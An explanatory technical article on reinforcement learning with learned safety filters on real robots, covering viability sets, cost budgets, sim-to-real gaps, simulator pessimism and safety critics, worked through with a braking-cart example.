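# Reinforcement learning with learned safety filters in the real world, without high-fidelity simulators

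## Reinforcement learning, safety filters and simulators

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves a controller by trial and error. Engineers use it to make robots walk and drones fly, and medical researchers have begun to use it to time treatments. On a real machine, an error can damage the machine or hurt people nearby, so engineers usually run the trials in a simulator and then copy the finished controller onto the machine. This requires an accurate simulator, which is often unavailable for systems that have complicated physics or include people.

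The alternative is to let the controller learn on the real system with a *safety filter*, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it could lead to failure. A *learned safety filter* uses data instead of known equations to detect danger. It is an open question how safe such a filter can make real-world learning without an accurate simulator, and whether this could be safer than trusting a simulator that is slightly wrong.

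### Learning by trial

The *state* describes the system at one moment: for a cart on a track, its position and speed. The *action* is what the controller does next, such as braking. After each action the system moves to a new state and the controller receives a *reward*, a number that the designer has set up so that higher means better. A *policy* is the rule by which a controller chooses an action from what it observes, and the *task policy* is the one in training to do the job. Training changes it so as to raise the total reward it can expect,

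$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance, and $\gamma$, a number a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Since the whole sum matters, the right action now may be one that pays off only much later.

The scheme fits very different systems. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that interact with people, including phone apps that support someone's health. For such an app, the state might include heart rate and reported stress, and the action is whether to send a notification. The app may decide twice a day, while a robot decides every millisecond.

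The learner has to find out which actions are good by trying them, including ones that are new to it. Researchers call this *exploration*. In the health app, a run of bad notifications can make the user delete the app, and the learner then gets no more data from that user.

A learner that gathers its own experience in this way learns *online*. An *offline* learner works from a fixed set of records that a person or another controller produced earlier. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each record holds a state, the action taken, the reward and the state that followed. Offline learning puts nobody at risk while it runs. But the learner cannot collect new data to correct its mistakes, as *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) points out. If the drivers who made the records always braked early, the learner can only guess what happens when a driver brakes late.

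### States that have not failed but are already lost

*Failure states* are outcomes a designer wants to rule out altogether, such as a collision or dangerously low blood glucose. It is not enough to forbid every action that leads straight into one.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on safety filters, uses the example of a car driving straight at a wall with limited acceleration. With illustrative numbers, a cart moves towards a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at no more than 1 m/s². Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the braking, $2^2/(2\times 1) = 2$ m. At 2.5 m from the wall, it can still stop in time. At 1.5 m, a check that looked only for contact would find nothing wrong, but the controller can no longer prevent a collision. Even if the cart brakes with full force from that instant, it reaches the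 wall one second later, still moving at 1 m/s.

A *viable state* is a state from which some sequence of actions still avoids every failure state. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, define the set of all such states, the *viability kernel*: a state belongs to it if at least one controller exists whose path from there never fails. From any state outside it, failure follows within finite time under every controller. For a cart at distance $d$ from the wall and moving towards it at speed $v$, the viable set is

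$$V = \{(d, v) : d \ge v^2/2\}.$$

At 1.5 m the highest viable speed is therefore about 1.73 m/s. The 2 in the formula depends on how hard the cart can brake. With half the braking, the same cart at 2 m/s needs 4 m to stop, so a state that was viable on a dry track may not be viable on a wet one. Finding the edge of $V$ requires some knowledge of how the real system responds to its controls, which a simulator normally supplies.

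In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) allow for random disturbances of any size, so they cannot guarantee safety for all time. They instead count a state as viable if some policy avoids failure with probability at least $1-\delta$ over $T$ steps, where the designer chooses a small $\delta$ and a finite $T$.

### What a filter does

A filter has to step in while the state is still viable. Some fighter jets already carry such a filter. Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident in May 2016, when a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The main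 controller in that case was a human, but a filter of this design works the same way with a neural network that nobody can inspect, which makes it attractive for reinforcement learning.

In its common form the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

$$a_{\text{out}} = \arg\min_{a}\ \|a - a_{\text{task}}\|^2 \quad \text{such that } a \text{ leads to a state in } V.$$

Here $a_{\text{task}}$ is the action that the task policy proposes, and $a$ ranges over every action the machine can physically take. The filter outputs the closest action to the proposed one that keeps the state viable, so an acceptable proposal passes unchanged. Suppose the filter runs ten times a second, the cart is 2.1 m from the wall at 2 m/s, and the task policy proposes to coast. The filter rejects coasting because after a tenth of a second the cart would be 1.9 m from the wall and would need 2 m to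 stop. It instead applies the gentlest braking that passes, about 0.5 m/s². At exactly 2 m, only full braking passes. Other designs don't search for the closest action but hand control to a *fallback policy*, a cautious policy trusted in advance. For the cart, this could simply be full braking.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a safety filter need not harm learning. Many researchers have assumed that it must, since the task policy never sees the results of the proposed actions that the filter replaces. The proof assumes a *perfect* filter, which always outputs a viable action and never alters an action that was already viable. With such a filter, no learning algorithm can leave the viable set during training, however bad its proposed actions are. Algorithms that normally converge still do so, and the final policy,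 run through the same filter, earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails. In simulated benchmark tasks, the filtered learners had no safety violations during training and performed at least as well as unfiltered ones.

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every training run starts in a viable state and that the system's behaviour does not change over time. The first assumption is the hard one to meet, because a perfect filter requires the exact boundary of $V$ on the real system, and a learned filter only estimates it.

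The formula itself also has weaknesses, which *FAITH* (2026) lists. The action closest to the proposed one may be poor for the task. When no action satisfies the condition, the formula does not select the least harmful one. For example, no action satisfies the condition for the cart at 1.5 m. Full braking would halve the impact speed, but the formula does not select it. A practical filter needs a separate rule for states where failure is unavoidable.

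### Budgets, averages and the time at which a limit applies

Much research on safe reinforcement learning uses no filter. The designer instead attaches a cost $c_t$ to undesirable events and sets a *cost budget* $d$, a limit on the expected total:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} c_t\Big] \le d.$$

(Here $d$ is a budget, not a distance.) In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) call this one of the most popular ways to state a safety requirement. They explain that it is popular because the left-hand side has the same form as the total reward, so methods built for rewards also apply to it.

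A budget on expected cost can permit rare catastrophes on individual runs, and Oh and colleagues object to cost budgets for this reason. Suppose a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the run, there is no discount, and the budget is 0.01. A policy that crashes in one run out of a hundred meets the budget exactly, yet it would wreck ten carts in a thousand runs on average. Discounting loosens the limit further because later failures count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash at step 500 has less than a hundredth of the weight of a crash at the start.

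Wachi and colleagues describe two stricter requirements. One limits the probability of *ever* entering a failure state during a run, and the other demands compliance at every step with probability 1. The chance of ever failing cannot exceed the expected number of steps spent in failure, so a tight enough limit on that number also limits the chance. The reverse does not hold. For example, a drone that strays into a forbidden zone in one flight out of a thousand, and stays there for fifty steps, has a failure probability of 0.001 but an expected count of 0.05. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the two formulations are not equivalent, and that robotics often needs the one based on probability. A perfect filter gives a stronger guarantee than either, because no run that starts from a viable state ever fails. Limiting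 an average is sensible when the harm is wear on a gearbox, but it is a poor description of what anyone wants when the harm is a death.

Methods also differ in *when* the limit has to hold. Mestres and colleagues note that the usual algorithms for cost budgets generally do not guarantee compliance during learning, even if the final policy complies. This hardly matters in a simulator, but on a real system the early policies are the worst ones, and their crashes do as much damage as any others. *Safe exploration* means trying unfamiliar actions in order to learn while keeping to the safety limits throughout training. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) requires the policy in every training episode to stay within the budget. Its guarantee covers all of training but limits only expected cost, so a single run can still exceed the budget. A strict filter added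 only after training protects the system during use, but not while the policy was learning.

### What simulators are for

Training in a simulator avoids the danger of training on the real system. Gazi and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning with deep neural networks has tended to succeed where the learner could practise at length on the target system or on a *high-fidelity simulator*, one accurate enough that a policy trained in it is meant to run unchanged on the real system. Their example is a program that beat champion human drivers at Gran Turismo, a realistic racing game. It trained entirely in simulation and then raced with no further learning. The races took place in the game itself, so the policy did not have to transfer to a physical car. Mestres and colleagues, by contrast, trained policies in simulation and ran them without further training on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot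 and a small Crazyflie drone. Such policies have to work despite the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between how the simulator and the real system respond to the same action.

Simulators have a second use, which people often confuse with the first. *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (Jiang, 2025) describes a conversation about using reinforcement learning to tune a wireless network. Jiang, a reinforcement learning researcher, suggested building a simulator first, and the collaborator replied that modelling how the beams reflect would be an enormous research project in itself. It took them a while to notice that they meant different things. The collaborator meant what Jiang calls a "digital twin", a near replica of the real system that yields the final policy, while Jiang meant a "vibe simulator", an easily built approximation for testing whether the planned method works at all.

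In a replica, the learner is free of the real system's restrictions and can crash a million times or return to any earlier state. A rough simulator has to copy those restrictions. If the real plant will provide only six months of records from cautious operators, the engineers must rehearse with simulated records of the same kind and quantity, using the same learning algorithm and final evaluation that they will use on the real ones. They then discard the resulting policy and repeat the procedure, which has now worked once, with real data.

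Jiang states that this can only rule out plans that had no chance of working, and that it guarantees nothing about the real system. It can still be worth doing because getting a standard algorithm to work on a new problem can take many attempts even in a fast simulator, and one round of data collection in a clinical trial can take months.

### Three meanings of "without a high-fidelity simulator"

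In the strictest sense, "without high-fidelity simulators" means using no simulator at all, so the policy learns from the real system, offline data, or both. If nobody knows how hard the cart can brake, the first measurement of its braking comes from its first fast approach to the wall. Someone therefore has to supply prior knowledge, perhaps from old driving records or a driver's rule of never exceeding walking pace.

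A looser meaning allows a crude simulator, which can be used for the rehearsals that Jiang recommends and to produce a cautious starting policy. Wendl and colleagues obtain their starting policies either from offline data or from an imperfect simulator. In the second case, they assume a known bound on the simulator's error, and the starting policy must keep within the cost budget for every system inside that bound. Suppose a crude model of the cart puts its braking between 0.7 and 1.3 m/s². A policy that plans for 0.7 m/s² leaves about 2.9 m to stop from 2 m/s. This wastes some track but keeps the cart off the wall, provided the bound is right.

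The third possibility is a *learned dynamics model*, a predictor of the next state fitted to recorded data. Eisele and colleagues fit several such predictors to an initial batch of data. Where the predictors disagree, *model uncertainty*, the kind that more data would reduce, is high. The researchers train the filter entirely inside the learned model, penalizing it equally for reaching a failure state and for entering states where the predictors disagree. The filtered task policy then acts in the real environment, the new data improve the model, and the next filter can be less restrictive.

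The learned model is arguably a simulator too, since a policy practises in it. But it is built from collected data, so nobody has to write down the physics, and its predictions deserve trust only near that data. Methods that don't need a physics simulator may still be tested in one. Eisele and colleagues report at least a hundredfold fewer failures during training than established methods, on a cart balancing a pole and on a two-legged walker, but a physics program stood in for the real world in both tests. Wendl and colleagues also ran their method on physical hardware.

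## How errors in a simulator become unsafe behaviour

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), researchers at OpenAI, noted in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* that most reinforcement learning training then took place in simulation. They expected a shift to training directly in the real world, because some of its complexities, such as how people interact with AI systems, are hard to simulate. They therefore wanted safe exploration to become a central research topic, and they published Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for testing it.

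Seven years later, the shift has mostly not happened. Nearly all modern research on robot walking trains policies in simulation first, according to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025). *What Matters for Sim-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) describes learning on the robot itself as far from standard practice. Researchers even use simulation for tasks that involve handling people. In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot entirely in simulation to lift a person from a bed into a wheelchair, then tested it on a 15 kg medical mannequin.

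The reasoning behind the forecast may still be sound. The claim that learning on the real system can be safer than learning in a simulator has four premises. The first is that simulators differ from reality in ways that matter for safety. The second is that training turns those differences into dangerous behaviour. The third is that more work inside the simulator cannot remove the danger. The fourth is that learning on the real system behind a filter does remove it, while causing fewer failures than it prevents. Each premise faces a serious objection, and the fourth is the hardest to defend.

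### What simulators get wrong

Many simulators treat a motor as a perfect source of torque. Bao and colleagues explain that a real motor is limited by voltage and temperature, and that its torque lags behind the command. A policy trained without this lag tends to move the real robot too aggressively or at the wrong moment, which makes the robot lose its balance. Small errors in the simulator's values for ground friction or stiffness can also upset a gait that worked in simulation.

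Other errors are omissions. *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* (Linial, Tennenholtz and Shalit, 2024) gives the example of a driving simulator whose pedestrians move realistically but lack the glance or gesture that shows they are about to cross. The paper also notes that a small error in each predicted step can grow into a completely wrong prediction over a long run.

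The resulting loss of performance can be large. In *UniBYD* (2025), a study of robot hands, policies succeeded in more than 95% of attempts in simulation but in only 62% on average on the real robot. These rates don't measure safety, because a grasp can fail harmlessly or succeed unsafely. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored robot arms on household tasks and checked separately for safety violations such as dropping or spilling something. Each trained policy committed a violation in between 6% and 21% of its successful runs. When the team repeated tasks on a real arm, the simulator had predicted fairly well which policy was safer, but the simulated and real violation rates were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.09). An engineer could therefore use such a simulator to choose between two policies, but would need real runs to learn how often either one will cause damage.

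A mismatch of a few millimetres between simulation and reality can matter. Hughes (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, studied a policy that had learned in simulation to pick up objects with a rigid gripper. When the real table was 6 mm higher than expected, safety stops occurred in 53.3% of attempts and the robot lifted the object in only 36.7%. Switching to a flexible gripper that the policy had never trained with cut safety stops to 16.7% and raised lifts to 63.3%, without any further learning. Real-world training should therefore be compared with cheap mechanical fixes as well as with better simulators.

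Some policies transfer well. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, reports that the robotics startup Figure trained a walking policy in simulation and moved it to a real robot "with no tweaks or changes", but that the strategy works less well for many other tasks. The first premise is therefore strong for tasks that depend on delicate contact or on people, and weaker for walking.

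### How training turns an error into a crash

The cart from the previous section approaches a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at no more than 1 m/s², so it needs 2 m to stop. Suppose its simulator has the brakes slightly too strong, at 1.25 m/s². The simulated cart stops in $2^2/(2\times 1.25) = 1.6$ m. If the reward favours arriving quickly, training finds the policy that keeps full speed until exactly 1.6 m and then brakes as hard as possible. This policy never crashes in simulation. The real cart, braking from the same point, reaches the wall at

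$$\sqrt{2^2 - 2\times 1\times 1.6} = \sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.9\ \text{m/s}.$$

The real cart hits the wall on every run. Reducing the simulator's error helps less than one might expect. If the simulated brakes are only 1% too strong, the policy waits until the cart is 1.98 m from the wall before braking, and the real cart still hits the wall at 0.2 m/s.

An error in the other direction does no damage. With simulated brakes of 0.8 m/s², the policy starts to brake at 2.5 m and the real cart stops with half a metre to spare. A complicated simulator contains errors of both kinds, but training draws the policy towards the dangerous ones, because a risky action that looks harmless in the simulator often earns a high reward. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) warns that a policy can frequently visit regions where the simulator underestimates the risk, and incur high safety costs there in reality.

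A safety filter computed from the same simulator does not catch the error. With the wrong brakes, the filter's viable set is $d \ge v^2/2.5$, and a cart at 1.6 m and 2 m/s is just inside it. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robotic manipulation, describes more generally how a policy that transfers successfully to the real robot may also carry over an invalid safety assumption. A filter fitted to real braking records would not have this particular fault.

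A designer can leave a margin for simulator error, as with the policy in the previous section that planned for braking at 0.7 m/s², but it is hard to know how much is enough when nobody has measured the error.

### A bound on the real cost

As, Qu and colleagues proved a limit on how much worse a policy can be in reality than in simulation. Their safety requirement is a cost budget, so the guarantee covers only the expected total cost.

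The proof compares the two systems one step at a time. Suppose the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $D(s,a)$ be the distance between where the simulator and the real system go next. (Both may be random. $D$ is then the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over all ways of pairing the simulator's possible next states with the real ones.) Let $L$ be the steepest rate at which the expected future cost changes between neighbouring states. A wrong next state then changes the expected future cost by at most $L \times D(s,a)$. Adding these differences over a whole run, with later steps discounted, gives

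$$C_{\text{real}} \;\le\; C_{\text{sim}} + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(s,a)\big].$$

Here $C_{\text{real}}$ and $C_{\text{sim}}$ are the policy's expected total costs in reality and in simulation, and the average on the right is over the states and actions the policy visits in simulation.

A policy can therefore meet its budget in simulation and exceed it in reality. The possible excess grows with the sim-to-real gap and with the time horizon. For example, when $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 99. If $L$ is 1 and the predicted next state is wrong by 0.001 on average, the extra term is about 0.1, which is ten times a budget of 0.01.

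But the average covers only states the policy visits, so a simulator can be badly wrong about skidding and still produce a safe policy if that policy drives too slowly to skid. The inequality also gives only an upper limit. It doesn't prove that a policy from a poor simulator will be dangerous, since the error may be in the harmless direction.

The bound is weakest near the edge of the viable set, because the proof needs $L$ to be finite. For a cart moving at 2 m/s under a careful driver, the expected number of crashes jumps from zero when the cart is just over 2 m away to one when it is just under, and no finite $L$ can account for that jump. Random disturbances smooth out the jump in most real systems, but $L$ can still be very large near the edge.

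### Why randomising the simulator is not enough

The usual remedy for simulator error is *domain randomisation*. The designer sets a range for each uncertain quantity, such as friction, mass or motor strength, and the program draws new values for each simulated run. The policy has to do well across all of them. The method is simple and runs on thousands of simulated machines in parallel, and many successful robots learned their skills this way.

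Domain randomisation improves robustness but does not ensure safety. One reason is that it averages over the simulated carts. Suppose the designer draws the cart's braking uniformly from 1 to 2 m/s², and the budget allows a crash in one simulated run out of a hundred. A policy with a fixed braking point can then wait until 1.98 m from the obstacle, because it crashes only with the weakest 1% of simulated brakes, those below 1.01 m/s². The real cart brakes at 1 m/s², so it crashes every time, even though that value is within the designer's range and the policy met its budget.

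The other reason is that all the simulators may share the same error. An example from As, Qu and colleagues, with numbers added here, has two actions. In every simulator, action A leads to a state that is both rewarding and costly with probability 0.6, and action B leads there with probability 0.5. In reality the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6. The cost budget allows a probability of up to 0.6. Training selects A because it earns more reward and just meets the budget in every simulator, but only B is safe in reality. Drawing more simulators from the same collection doesn't change this result. The same failure can occur however close the simulators are to the real system, although the excess cost becomes small when they are very close.

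They also trained a policy to drive a race car in a simulator that ignored the forces between tyre and ground, and evaluated it in one that included them. Widening the range of a throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 still left the policy over its cost budget, because no value of that parameter reproduces a sliding tyre.

### Pessimism in simulation

SPiDR, the method that As, Qu and colleagues propose, keeps domain randomisation and adds a charge for uncertainty. At every step of training, the program takes the current state and action and computes the next state in several copies of the simulator, each with different parameters. It then measures how far the copies disagree. If $v(s,a)$ is the variance of their predictions, added up over all the components of the state, training uses the cost

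$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a)$$

in place of the original cost $c$. The number $\lambda$ sets the degree of pessimism. Eight copies were enough to keep the policy within budget in the three simulated tasks where the researchers varied the number, and the extra computing time was small.

On the cart, the copies' predictions match while it coasts and differ most under full braking, because the copies have different brake strengths. Penalising the policy for these differences encourages it to slow down early and gently, even without an explicit rule to keep its distance from the wall. This leaves spare braking power if the brakes turn out to be weak.

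If the penalty is at least as large as the true effect of the sim-to-real gap, then any policy that meets the budget in the pessimistic simulator also meets it in reality. This condition is hard to guarantee, because disagreement between copies is only a stand-in for the gap, and the proof that it is a good one assumes that the real system resembles the randomised collection. If every copy leaves out the tyres, their predictions can agree and still be wrong. SPiDR nevertheless stayed within budget in the race-car test between two simulators, while the three methods it was compared with did not, presumably because the copies disagreed in many of the situations where sliding would have mattered.

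The researchers then ran policies on two real robots, with five trials per policy on a small remote-controlled race car and ten on a four-legged Unitree Go1. The car incurred cost for leaving the arena and for hitting obstacles, with harder impacts counting for more. On the Go1, cost counted the moments when any joint entered the outer quarter of its range, where the legs can collide with each other. Ordinary domain randomisation met the budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both robots, while SPiDR met it on both. SPiDR also drove the car better, since the less cautious policies tended to overshoot the target, and its policies completed every Go1 trial without a fall.

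A simpler form of pessimism did worse. The car trained in simulation with a cost budget of zero still exceeded its original budget in reality. The training algorithm could not find a policy with zero cost.

These results are strong evidence against the third premise, that work inside the simulator cannot remove the danger. For two robots, about an hour of modified simulation removed most of it. But choosing $\lambda$ still required real experience. The researchers started with a high value on the real robot and lowered it until the measured cost came close to the budget. If the starting value is high enough, the first real run is safe and later runs serve to recover performance. Judging what is high enough requires prior knowledge of the size of the gap.

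### What simulation does better

The best argument against learning on the real system is that failures in simulation hurt nobody. In the bed-to-wheelchair study, Miller and colleagues first trained a standard method five times on the longer version of the task. One policy carried the simulated person upside down by the ankles, two launched the person into the air, and only one succeeded. To prevent all these failures with a real person, a safety filter would have needed to recognise a safe way of holding someone before the robot had learned any.

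Simulation is also fast. Bao and colleagues estimate that learning a stable walk takes tens of millions of interactions, which would mean months of continuous operation on hardware. The robot's parts would wear out, and someone would have to watch it and pick it up after every fall. Miller and colleagues ran 2,048 simulated robots at once and trained a competitive policy in about an hour.

Simulation also lets engineers produce rare dangers whenever they like. A real robot may walk for weeks before it meets the kind of push that would knock it over. To imitate spasms, Miller and colleagues applied random forces of 300 to 500 newtons to the simulated person's chest, which nobody could do to a real patient, and the policy learned a tighter hold. Peng and colleagues argue more generally that physical damage is costly and hard to reverse, and that there are too many dangerous situations to learn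 about them mainly from real failures.

However, rehearsal works only for dangers that the simulator represents correctly. The wheelchair in the same study could not move in simulation, so the policy learned to push against it in a way that would tip a real one. The demonstration on the mannequin also did not test whether the policy's practised reactions would work on hardware, because the robot replayed recorded movements without reacting to what happened.

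Real data can mislead too, as Linial and colleagues show with a calculation. In medical terms, suppose treatment A works better than treatment B for both mild cases (1/2 against 1/3) and severe ones (1/4 against 1/6). Doctors give A to severe cases and B to mild ones, and nobody records the severity. In the records, A then succeeds a quarter of the time and B a third of the time, so an offline learner will prefer B, the worse treatment, however many records it has. A learner that chooses the treatments itself avoids this problem even if it cannot see the severity, because it gives both treatments to a mixture of cases and its results show that A is better, though it has to treat some patients with B to find out.

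### Pretraining in simulation, then learning on the robot

The two approaches can be combined by training a policy in simulation and then continuing to train it on the hardware. In the February 2026 study where they called online learning far from standard practice, As, Tirumala and colleagues did this in more than a hundred training runs on real robots. An arm had to find and lift a cube using camera images, a Unitree Go1 had to follow joystick commands, and a race car had to park quickly at a target.

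All three initially did worse on the real robot than they did later. The arm usually found the cube but often failed to grasp it, and the car overshot its target. For the Go1, the researchers had deliberately restricted the simulated training to leave room for improvement. A separate test with the Go1 gives more reason to distrust simulated scores. A policy trained on 128 randomised simulations did as well in simulation as one trained on 8,192, but on the real robot it was less stable and earned much less reward.

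Continuing to train on the real robot could leave the policy worse than it was before. The algorithm uses a *critic*, a learned estimate of the total reward that will follow each action. On the real robot, the policy reaches states where the critic's estimates from simulation are wrong, often too high. Training then shifts the policy towards actions whose rewards the critic overestimates, and these lead to even less familiar states.

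The researchers found three changes that help:

- The algorithm keeps earlier data, from simulation or previous real runs, and mixes it with the new data. In the main experiments half of each batch was old at first, and the share gradually fell to zero.
- The robot collects some real data with the unchanged policy before any learning starts. This mattered for the Go1 and the car but not for the arm.
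- The policy changes slowly. The algorithm updates it once for every twenty updates of the critic, and in smaller steps. Without this, training was unstable on all three robots.

With these changes, the arm reached an almost perfect success rate after about ten minutes, including time spent resetting the cube. Collecting the information missing from the simulator evidently took little time once the policy was already roughly right.

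The study supports the part of the fourth premise that says real interaction can correct a simulator's errors quickly. It provides less evidence on how many failures happen along the way, because the experiments measured reward, and people still had to reset the robots and keep them safe. As, Tirumala and colleagues also argue that learning from scratch on hardware would probably be very unsafe and slow, but they did not test this. If they are right, the claim can at most be that real-world learning behind a safety filter may be safer than using a simulator-trained policy unchanged, while a crude simulator remains useful for the first steps.

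### Comparing the total harm

Whether real training is worth its failures depends on how long the policy will be in use afterwards. Let $a$ be the number of failures per hour with the policy from simulation and $b$ the number per hour after further training on the real system. Let $F$ be the number of failures during that training. After $T$ hours of use, the first option has caused $aT$ failures and the second $F + bT$. Real training has the lower total once

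$$T > \frac{F}{a-b}.$$

In an illustrative example, a warehouse cart with a policy trained in simulation has 0.02 collisions per hour, or one every fifty hours. Further training in the real world causes 6 collisions and lowers the rate to 0.005 per hour. After $6/0.015 = 400$ hours of work, the new policy has prevented as many collisions as the training caused. A single cart working eight hours a day takes fifty days to reach that point, while fifty carts sharing the policy take one day.

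A learned filter lowers $F$. If it prevents five of the six training collisions, the break-even time falls from 400 hours to about 67. A better simulator lowers $a$, which lengthens the break-even time. If pessimistic training of the kind used in SPiDR brings the simulated policy down to 0.006 collisions per hour, real training with six collisions takes 6,000 hours to break even. If continued training damages the policy, so that $b$ is no lower than $a$, real training never breaks even. For a fair comparison, the simulated policy should also have the same filter during use, which lowers $a$ further.

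Nobody knows $a$ or $b$ before the decision. If simulated and real violation rates are as weakly related as Peng and colleagues found, $a$ cannot be estimated from the simulator, and $b$ is a forecast of how well the training will go. Both rates may also change before the break-even time, for instance if a new floor is laid in the warehouse.

The formula counts every failure equally, regardless of severity. Collisions during training may be less severe than later ones, because an engineer can limit the cart's speed while it learns, or more severe, because an untrained policy behaves more erratically. Weighting each failure by the damage it causes solves part of the problem, but someone then has to decide how to weigh damage to a cart against injury to a person.

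A rule based only on total harm also ignores who bears it. The training failures affect the people near the first cart, while the lower failure rate benefits everyone who works near a cart later. Under such a rule, it would be acceptable to injure six testers to spare seven warehouse workers, even if the testers had never agreed to the risk.

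## How a safety filter is learned from experience

For the cart, an engineer can calculate the edge of the viable set from the stopping distance. Nobody can derive such a formula for a walking robot, so its filter has to learn the edge from records of what followed each action. Most learned filters do this with a *safety critic*, a learned function that estimates how dangerous an action is in a given state, including any danger it leads to later.

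### The safety critic

The designer first chooses a harm function $h(s)$, which is positive in failure states and zero or negative everywhere else. The danger $Q(s,a)$ is the greatest harm that will ever occur if the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as safely as possible. *FAITH*, whose filter for humanoid robots appears below, states the rule that this quantity obeys:

$$Q(s,a) = \max\Big\{h(s),\ \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big\}.$$

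Here $s'$ is the next state, and $a'$ ranges over the actions available there. The rule takes the minimum because the controller can choose its next action. The maximum means that a failure now counts even if everything afterwards is harmless. An action is acceptable if its danger is zero or less, and a state is viable if it has at least one acceptable action. Control engineers call the theory behind this rule Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Unlike a cost budget, the rule does not add up harm over time, so repeated near misses do not count as a collision.

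The rule defines $Q$ in terms of itself, and a program solves it by starting from a rough guess and applying the rule repeatedly. For the cart, let $h$ be the number of metres by which it has passed the position of the wall, so that $h=-1.5$ when the cart is 1.5 m short of it. (The calculation treats the wall as a line on the floor that the cart can cross.) The controller decides once a second whether to coast or to brake at 1 m/s². Braking from 2 m/s takes the cart 1.5 m in the first second and 0.5 m in the next, after which it stands still. The first guess for every action is simply the present harm. At 2 m/s, the updates give:

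| Distance to the wall | Action | First guess | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | brake | −2.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2.5 m | coast | −2.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 m | brake | −2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 m | coast | −2 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1.5 m | brake | −1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 m | coast | −1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

If the cart brakes at 1.5 m, one second later it is exactly at the line, still moving at 1 m/s. The harm there is 0, so the first update gives $\max\{-1.5, 0\} = 0$ and braking looks barely acceptable. The same update raises the danger of being at the line at 1 m/s to 0.5, because the cart needs another half metre to stop. The second update passes this value back to the state at 1.5 m, where both actions now have positive danger, so that state is not viable. At 2 m only braking is acceptable, which agrees with the stopping distance.

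This calculation used the cart's known response to its brakes. A learning program has only records, each with a state, an action, the harm and the next state. For each record, the program computes the right-hand side of the rule from its current estimates and adjusts a neural network so that its output moves closer to that value. The records can come from any policy, including an unsafe one. When an action consists of dozens of joint commands, the program cannot try every possible $a'$ to find the minimum, so *FAITH* trains a second network, the *backup actor*, to propose the least dangerous action and uses that proposal instead.

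### Why the critic needs a discount, and what the discount distorts

Applying the rule repeatedly does not always correct a bad guess. Suppose the network initially assigns a danger of 5 to a cart parked 1 m from the wall. The cart stays where it is, so its next state is the same as its current one, and the update gives $\max\{-1, 5\} = 5$. The correct answer is −1, but every later update also gives 5.

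Fisac and colleagues removed this problem in 2019 by adding a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts. The rule becomes

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\Big\{h(s),\ \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big\}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first update for the parked cart gives $0.1\times(-1) + 0.9\times 5 = 4.4$. Each further update removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the estimate settles at −1. An update that shrinks every error in this way is a *contraction*. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the run continues for another step.

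Discounting gives the wrong answer for some states. The discounted rule mixes the present harm into the worst future harm, and the present harm is never the larger of the two. Discounted danger is therefore never above true danger, so any error from discounting makes the filter too permissive. For example, braking from 2 m/s at 1.5 m from the line has a true danger of 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the discounted value is about 0.26, which is still positive. With $\gamma = 0.7$ it is about −0.2, and the filter approves an action that ends beyond the line. A controller that decides ten times a second needs a discount much closer to 1, because two seconds then contain twenty steps and $0.9^{20}$ is only about 0.12.

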